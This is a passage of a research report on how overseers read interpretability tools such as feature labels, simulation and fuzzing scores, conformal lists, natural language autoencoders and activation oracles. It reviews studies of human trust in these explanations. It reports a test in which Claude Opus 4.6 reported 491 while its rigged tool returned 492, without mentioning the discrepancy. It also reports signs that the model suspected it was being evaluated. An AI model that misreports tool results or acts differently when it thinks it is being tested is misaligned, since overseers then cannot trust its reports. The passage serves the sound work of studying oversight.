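A list can also leave out the probabilities and instead be longer for harder cases. *Conformal prediction* is a method for building such lists. Researchers take cases whose right answers they know and choose a cut-off at which the lists would have included the right answer in, say, 95% of them. On similar new cases, the lists should then include the right answer about 95% of the time on average.

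*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared these lists with fixed-length lists in a preregistered randomised trial. People were more accurate with the conformal lists in all three classification tasks, though they were not always faster with a list than without help. This suggests that PRISM's five labels for every feature may be a poor choice. A feature with one clear meaning should have one line, so that readers can take a longer list as a sign that the meaning is uncertain.

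Setting the cut-off for a conformal list of feature meanings would require a few hundred features with known meanings, and the 95% would hold on average across features, not for each one. The list also assumes that only one candidate is right, so it can't describe a mixture like the invented feature's. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says it is unclear how people should best use such a list. Someone given three candidates without probabilities still has to decide which to act on.

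*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of AI support for clinicians: probabilities for several diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and images of similar lesions. The probabilities for several diagnoses worked better than the similar images. This doesn't establish that overseers should prefer weighted alternatives to example lists, because a feature, unlike a skin lesion, doesn't usually have one correct reading from a short, established list. Faulty AI support also misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

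### Costs, and a safer card

Several possible meanings with probabilities take longer to read than a single label. At 240 words a minute, five labels of eight words each take ten seconds, so a hundred features take about 17 minutes, compared with about three minutes for single labels and nearly seven hours for full example lists. A bigger problem may be that longer lists make people more confident, as longer explanations did for Steyvers and colleagues' participants.

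The percentages can also look more precise than they are. A share of about 62% estimated from 25 passages has a margin of error of 19 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 43% to 81%. Counts such as "16 of 25" show how small the sample is, and readers are less likely to mistake them for credences.

The most serious problem is that the list may omit a true meaning. Percentages that add up to 100 suggest that the list is complete, even if nobody checked. A "none of these" row partly fixes this. If no passage in a random sample of n falls into that row, the share of passages with an unlisted meaning could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 12% for 25 passages and 0.3% for 1,000. This limit applies only to text like the sample, so a sample of novels won't reveal a meaning that appears only in computer code.

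A card for the invented feature that takes account of these problems might look like this:

| Layer 20, feature 4117: what the passages are about | All 1,000 activating passages | Strongest 200 | Weakest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding information | 620 | 190 | 60 |
| Surprise parties and gifts | 250 | 10 | 75 |
| Passwords and encryption | 130 | 0 | 65 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who investigates only strong activations should use the "Strongest 200" column. If she investigates every activation, she should expect nearly two in five to be about parties or passwords, no matter how many cases of hiding information she has already found.

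## Showing how well an explanation predicts the feature

An overseer given a label, an example list or weighted alternatives has to judge for herself how well the explanation fits the feature. A score measures this fit, but it depends heavily on which passages are in the test.

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the simulation score in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model called the simulator receives the explanation and a passage, but no activations. For each token, it predicts how strongly the feature will activate. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the real activations aᵢ and the predictions pᵢ over all the tokens in the test:

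r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

Suppose the simulator receives the label "hiding information from someone" and the sentence "She quietly concealed it from auditors", with each word as one token.

| | She | quietly | concealed | it | from | auditors |
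|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The numerator is 64.7 and the denominator is √(61.3 × 82.8), so r is about 0.91. If we add two words from passages about surprise parties, "party" and "balloons", the feature has activations of 5 and 4 on them, but the simulator predicts 0 for both because nothing in the label suggests a party. r then falls to about 0.71, although the label hasn't changed. A researcher who tests the label only on the strongest passages, which include no surprise parties, will report 0.91.

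The simulator was wrong about whether the feature was active on two of the six words, "quietly" and "it", so a score of 0.91 does not mean "91% right". The score also doesn't measure the overall size of the predictions, since doubling all of them would leave r unchanged. Six words are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if activations were independent and normally distributed, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.36 to 0.99.

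Only about 0.6% of the original neuron explanations scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI described the vast majority as scoring poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. SAE features tend to score higher. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, features from a small model averaged between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the text collection.

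### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the language model must make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced cheaper tests that require only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, a language model called the scorer uses the explanation to predict which of several passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 with simulation.

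A common way to report the results is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others. Guessing gives 50%. The 80% calculated earlier for the invented label is a balanced accuracy. It would be 99% if the activating passages included only the strongest ones, all of which the label covers.

Detection doesn't test whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. The invented label would get full credit for the sentence about the auditors even if the feature fired only on job titles. Fuzzing does test the tokens, but it can miss errors about context. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on phrases such as "is needed", which their explainer described as verbs linking a subject to additional information. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked.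 It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs appear in many kinds of passages and the explanation doesn't specify which ones activate the feature.

An explanation can also score high on fuzzing and very low on simulation. One about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer could do well just by checking whether the marked text was a web address, whereas the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature. Overseers therefore need to know which test a score comes from.

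All three tests have trouble catching explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Simulation favours the broad one, since researchers have traditionally run it mostly on activating passages. Detection and fuzzing include more inactive passages, but random ones will rarely contain "stop". Passages that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, such as "the bus stop", would show that the explanation is too broad.

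Scores are probably most useful for choosing between explanations of the same feature. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues' explainer was first given only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and it wrote about buffers that separate or protect things. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the explanation from the strongest passages, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89, while the one from the wider range vaguely described prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. No fixed rule about which passages to show would have produced the better explanation for both features, but it could be found each time by comparing scores.

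The scores also agree moderately with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the raters did not have to rely on the explanations for anything.

### How much the test setup matters

Van der Ben and colleagues, who found that a new random draw of passages changes which features look best explained, also varied other parts of the procedure one at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

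ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

which is near 1 if each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and near 0 if a feature's score in one test says nothing about its score in the next. They call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good. Each cell shows the result for Pythia-160M, a very small model, and then for the larger Apertus-8B.

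| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation scores are the least consistent across random draws, but they hardly change when someone rewords the explanation. Fuzzing scores change a lot even when the rewording preserves the explanation's meaning. Differences in scores between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature that tracks something in computer code may be easier to explain on code than on Wikipedia. However, Van der Ben and colleagues found poor consistency even between two collections of general web text, where a difference of this kind is less likely to be the cause.

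Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features were steadier, with mean detection scores on that model staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections. But an overseer usually relies on the score of one feature, which is less reliable than an average. Larger tests would presumably help, since scores should vary less with several hundred passages than with ten or twenty.

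A random test can miss a rare feature entirely. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including neither, in which case it can't show whether the explanation is right. Zhang and Wang also found that the features contributing most to a model's total activation were systematically harder to explain than the rest. An average that counts every feature equally therefore makes an SAE look more explainable than it is on the features an overseer will meet most often.

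### Getting a score without the explanation

A test can give very consistent scores without measuring the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 activating passages and 5 inactive ones. According to Chen's reconstruction, the software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in inactive passages, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. A similar rule that was not given the number reached 0.902 on 500 further features, where the language models scored 0.844.

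Simulation tests also have shortcuts that don't require the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is the peak in 91% of them. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73. In OpenAI's data, the five strongest passages always come first. On 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout those five passages and 0 elsewhere gave 0.227, whereas GPT-4's predictions from the explanations averaged 0.160.

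None of this shows that the language models used the shortcuts. GPT-4 was never shown the order of the passages. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks did not reveal the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, about the same as guessing, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the shortcuts change how features rank, although the test for this failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted. The results still change what counts as a good score, because a fuzzing score of 0.84 is impressive compared with 0.5 but much less so compared with 0.97. The consistency study could not have revealed this, since a shortcut that is present in every version of a test does not make the scores vary.

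Chen also shows how to measure what an explanation contributes. For 49 features, Chen cut passages at random positions, so that the strongest token could be anywhere, and ran the simulation once with the right explanations and once with the explanations shuffled among the features. The simulator, a commercial model called Jev that chooses from a fixed set of answers, averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.194 and 0.019. These scores are much lower than 0.73, but they are better evidence that the explanations help predict the features, because almost all of the score disappears when the explanations are shuffled.

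### Well-explained features that matter little

A high score, even from a sound test, does not show that the feature matters to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two language models while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. Some had random feature directions, some had directions that could move only slightly from a random start, and some had random settings for what activates each feature. These SAEs should have scored badly if a good score required finding the model's real features. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For editing specific facts in the model's output using features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

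The partly random SAEs had still learned something, because training adjusted their other parts. The scores do reveal a complete lack of training. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, features from an untrained SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with about 0.76 for trained SAEs and 0.51 for random explanations. The explanations in Korznikov and colleagues' tests may still have been accurate, because the texts that activate an arbitrary direction can have a real pattern in common, as they did for random directions in BERT, and a language model can describe that pattern correctly.

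The link between scores and *steering*, which means changing a model's output by turning a feature up, is also weak. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, using a form of detection, and a steering score, for which a language model judged whether the altered output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time ((1 + 0.298) / 2 ≈ 0.65). The link was strongest in SAEs with the fewest active features. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

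Their study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show how well a single explanation's score predicts that feature's effect. Paulo and colleagues studied individual features and found a slight negative relationship between fuzzing scores and scores for explanations of what a feature does to the output. One feature made the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. An overseer who discarded every low-scoring explanation would lose features like this.

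### How a stated accuracy affects people

No published experiment appears to have measured how a simulation score changes people's trust in an explanation. The closest evidence concerns other systems, mostly models with a stated accuracy that predict how a date or a loan will turn out.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 people predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their answer. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All participants saw the same model predictions, so differences in trust between the groups could only come from the stated accuracy.

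People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, but a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as none. People's final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time without a stated accuracy and about 80% of the time with the highest stated accuracies, according to a later summary in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023). So people's reliance on the model did not closely track its stated accuracy.

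Halfway through the experiment, Yin and colleagues told participants that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 predictions. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment, with 757 people, stating an accuracy of 90% rather than 60% gave no detectable advantage to a model that had been right only 55% of the time. In a third, with 1,042 people, stating 90% rather than 50% still had an effect, even when the model had performed that badly. Poor results therefore weaken the influence of an inflated number but don't reliably remove it. Overseers rarely get such feedback, so their situation is closer to that of participants before the feedback, when the stated accuracy had more influence.

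When people do see results, they may give them too much weight. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with 1,224 people and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably affect whether people followed them. The model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions had a larger effect on whether people followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest this may be irrational because the sample is so small. A model that gets 11 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 34% to 74%.

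Explaining what an accuracy score means may not be enough to help people decide when to rely on a system. He and colleagues used familiar analogies to explain a stated accuracy of 75% to people making loan decisions. In two experiments, with 281 and 248 participants, the analogies did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own ability. An overseer who has already formed a theory about a feature may also be overconfident, and so underrate a good explanation.

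Numbers can also impress people who don't understand them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a case study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people with and without a background in AI judged three kinds of explanation for an AI agent's actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one used ordinary language without giving reasons, and one showed only the numbers with which the agent rated its possible actions. In the scenario, according to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), participants were stranded on another planet and could get food only from a remote depot.

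People with and without a background in AI both had unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with the background associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they could not fully make sense of them. Some of those without it took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the agent was intelligent. The study examined how people perceived an agent, and does not show how often a number leads people to accept a false explanation. But a correlation of 0.91 is also hard to interpret without context, and overseers with technical training may be no less likely than others to be impressed by it.

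### A score an overseer can use

The evidence on automated scores suggests the following procedure.

1. Choose passages that the explainer has not seen, with the same coverage and near misses as a good example list, and cut them at random positions.
2. Score the explanation, then score explanations of other features on the same passages. Also report the best score that a simple rule can get without any explanation.
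3. Repeat the test on at least ten fresh draws of passages and report the lowest and highest scores.
4. Find the largest errors in both directions, and count how often each kind occurs.
5. If the score helped to choose the explanation, score the winner again on new passages.

The last step corrects for luck. If ten explanations are equally good and the random draw makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.08 too high on average.

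For the invented feature, the results might look like this:

| Layer 20, feature 4117: "hiding information from someone" | Strongest passages | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation score | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Same test with other features' labels | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Best rule that ignores the label | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Lowest and highest of ten draws | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.62 to 0.79 |

Below the scores, the card would show some of the predictions. The whole-range test here has 100 activating passages and 100 near misses.

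| Passages | Number | Example | Predicted | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding information | 62 | "concealed" in "She quietly concealed it from auditors" | 7 | 8 |
| Surprise parties and gifts | 25 | "party" in "The party began when Sam opened the door" | 0 | 5 |
| Passwords and encryption | 13 | "password" in "Choose a password with eight characters" | 0 | 3 |
| Near misses with a false alarm | 9 | "hid" in "The cat hid under the sofa" | 6 | 0 |
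| Other near misses | 91 | "sofa" in "They bought a sofa for the auditors" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the feature has an activation of 5 in a transcript of the model's work. An overseer who has seen only the score of 0.91 will probably conclude that the model is dealing with concealment. The card shows her that a passage about a party can produce the same activation, so she should read the transcript first. If the activation were 9.5, the score for the strongest passages would apply.

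The counts matter as much as the examples. People in the speed-dating experiments gave a lot of weight to 20 results, so a card that showed only the worst errors might make an overseer reject a useful label. With the counts, she can see that false alarms affect 9 of the 100 near misses, and that the missed passages fall into two groups. To improve the label, researchers could add surprise parties and passwords to it and run the test again. If they had seen only the 0.91, they would have had no reason to do this.

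## Reading free-text descriptions of a model's internal state

Labels, example lists, weighted alternatives and scores all describe one feature at a time. An overseer puzzled by something a model did usually wants to know what was happening inside it at a particular moment, when many features were active together. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe a whole activation (the full list of numbers at one layer and one token) in ordinary sentences. These descriptions often read like notes about what the model was thinking, which makes them easy to read and probably easy to overtrust.

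### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system at Anthropic from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. It never sees the text that produced the activation. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for paragraphs that lead to a better reconstruction. Researchers report the result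 as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

which is 0 for a useless reconstruction and 1 for a perfect one. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the paragraphs turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of text passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbalizer for straying far from that style. To get the summaries, they asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The verbalizer thus learned to write about thoughts partly from Claude's guesses, so when an explanation sounds like introspection, that may partly reflect this training.

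### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Reconstruction tests whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can pass this test without describing the activation accurately. If the verbalizer wrote "king" for every court official, and the reconstructor learned to decode the word that way, the reconstruction would be excellent even though the text would usually be false.

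In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes of this kind in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor depended on that wording much less, so the wording's meaning was largely private to the original pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction. But a code that used "king" for "official" would survive translation, so their test is better at ruling out codes in the wording than codes in the claims.

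Other false claims remain in the descriptions because the reconstruction hardly depends on them. Dingeto used a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes detectably harmed the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test often misses claims that affect it. Masking the content words, however, ruined the reconstruction, so it seems to depend on the gist of the description.

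In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's sincere summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The first explained 0.70 of the variance and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were false. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of each passage correctly in the false summaries. Another autoencoder, trained using only the paragraph about the last word, reached 0.67.

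### Asking questions instead

An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Oracles have uncovered secrets that researchers planted in models. An overseer can also ask an oracle a direct question instead of reading several paragraphs about other things.

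However, the question itself suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks its user is Russian may say yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an autoencoder that mentions Russian without being asked had no hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to ten points. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty, so a confident answer is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Even a right answer can be uninformative. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle may rebuild the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, when the overseer could have just read the text.

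### Which claims are more often true

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the explanations into claims and judged each one against the text. Zhang and Turner give the percentages:

| Kind of claim | Example | True of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
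| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the source gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could correctly conclude from this explanation that the passage is about someone's real name, but would be wrong to rely on any of the three names.

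Repetition can also help readers judge whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more often true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. Ten explanations that repeat a claim are still much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because the same verbalizer wrote them all from similar activations.

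Researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims in an explanation. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the results for individual texts were too noisy for an overseer to check a single claim this way.

Training doesn't seem to weed out false claims, as one might expect it to if true claims help more. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude autoencoders and seems to rise in smaller open models. The share of true claims from Zhang and Turner's normally trained autoencoder fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, and Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose with reconstruction quality in all three models they trained.

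Lek and colleagues also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations. These figures may be somewhat too high, since a correct guess about what comes next could count as unsupported. Yet a language model that saw only the explanations picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. An explanation can therefore be very useful as a whole even when most of its claims are unsupported. The judges in all these studies were language models, so the results concern the accuracy of the explanations, not people's trust in them.

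Better training may make these descriptions more accurate. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of making one best guess. This lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, and the explanations stayed about as useful. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first recover the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it. An overseer can inspect the recovered text.

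### Claims about what the model thinks

These error rates cover only claims about the input text, because only those can be checked. Overseers care more about claims such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which appeared in an explanation while Opus 4.6 was taking a safety test. No transcript can confirm that the model had this thought. The 64% figure for themes doesn't apply to such claims, and nobody knows the right figure for them.

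There is some indirect evidence. Explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and they tended to suggest this less often when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that merely tracked artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. Similarly, the method produced two false positives in 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The subject of a conversation can evidently be mistaken for a belief of the model, just as a feature that activates on spy novels can be mistaken for a plan to deceive.

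### A misreported tool result

In one test of Opus 4.6, a reading led to a hypothesis and then to a check. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result and did not mention the discrepancy.

According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the first analysis found SAE features related to bugs and deception, which made researchers suspect that the model had lied deliberately. The autoencoder's explanations suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer rather than the tool's. They mentioned deception only from the point where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

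As an independent check, the researchers used an attribution graph, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, the first more than the second. This supports the hypothesis about where 491 came from, though it can't settle what the model intended. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model reports 492.

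It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. The system card describes the attribution graph first and mentions the autoencoder (which it calls an activation oracle) only for the tokens after the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also found that Claude Opus could guess the hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone, in this case and in the three others they examined from the same paper. In their main experiment, language models predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Predictions made with access to an autoencoder, an activation oracle or SAE features were no better than those made by reading the transcript. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the causal link between them only 0.6% of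 the time.

### A reading procedure

An overseer can turn the habits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe into a procedure. This report adds a first step so that she can tell whether the explanations have taught her anything.

1. Write down the causes that the behaviour alone suggests.
2. Generate explanations for about ten neighbouring tokens before the behaviour and ten after it.
3. Look for themes, and ignore names, numbers and quotations that appear only once.
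4. Check every claim about the text against the transcript.
5. Note whether claims about the model's thinking first appear before or after the behaviour.
6. Turn any claim that matters into a prediction, and test it with a method that doesn't use the autoencoder.

For example, suppose the invented feature for hiding information is active while a model drafts an email about a colleague's surprise party. An overseer reads the explanations for ten tokens:

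| Claim | Tokens | Transcript | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is keeping a secret | 9 of 10 | True, the party is a surprise | Accept as a theme |
| The email names a bakery | 1 of 10 | False | Ignore |
| The assistant is hiding something from the user | 4 of 10 | Can't settle it | Rerun with a party that is no secret |

If the last claim disappears when the party is no longer a secret, the verbalizer probably attributed the user's secret to the assistant. If the claim remains, she should investigate further.

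Reading the explanations is slow because each can run to about 500 tokens. Twenty of them take about half an hour to read, compared with four minutes for the full example list. Generating them also takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Nobody appears to have tested these habits on other readers. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations for signs that the model suspected a test, and they agreed with an automated grader on 97% of them. This shows that people and the grader interpret the text alike, but it doesn't show that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat such explanations as testimony, or assume that a model did nothing wrong because its explanations don't mention wrongdoing. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*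 (2026), may encourage this with its subtitle, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", although it also advises readers to look for themes and corroborate what they find.

Researchers could easily study part of this question by showing people explanations without the source text and asking how likely each claim is to be true of that text. With the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, well-calibrated readers would give average estimates of about 64% for claims about themes and 24% for claims about details. For claims about the model's thinking, researchers would still have no correct answers to compare against, except perhaps in models they have trained to keep a known secret.

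## Arranging the review so that people check explanations

An overseer can accept a feature's label, such as "hiding information from someone", at a glance, or she can first test it on a few new passages. Whether she tests it depends partly on how her work is arranged, for instance on whether she has to make a prediction before she sees the answer. Most of the evidence comes from studies of advice, in which an AI proposes an answer and people decide whether to follow it. Feature explanations are easier to check than most such advice. Someone who doubts an AI's answer to an exam question often has nothing to check it against, but an overseer who doubts a label can run the model on a new passage and see whether the feature fires.

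### Earlier studies

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied 1,626 people who judged beer or book reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies the AI had been more accurate, so anything that made people follow it more often would have looked like an improvement.

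People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. An overseer usually can't tell that a label is wrong by looking at it, so unless she runs a test, her situation is probably closer to the other two tasks.

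Professionals also overtrust explanations of models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools that chart how a model uses its inputs. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. Only one noticed that the same job category appeared under three names. In a survey of 197 data scientists, many leaned towards deploying a model even when its explanations were nonsensical, though this was less common among more experienced people. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available, and overseers could easily trust labels on a public website for the same reason. The tools explained models that predict income from a table, but the data scientists'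 task was much like an overseer's.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before they accepted advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. In two ordinary designs, people saw the advice and its explanation immediately. In three others, depending on the design, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient and how often they followed wrong advice.

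| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Thinking-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

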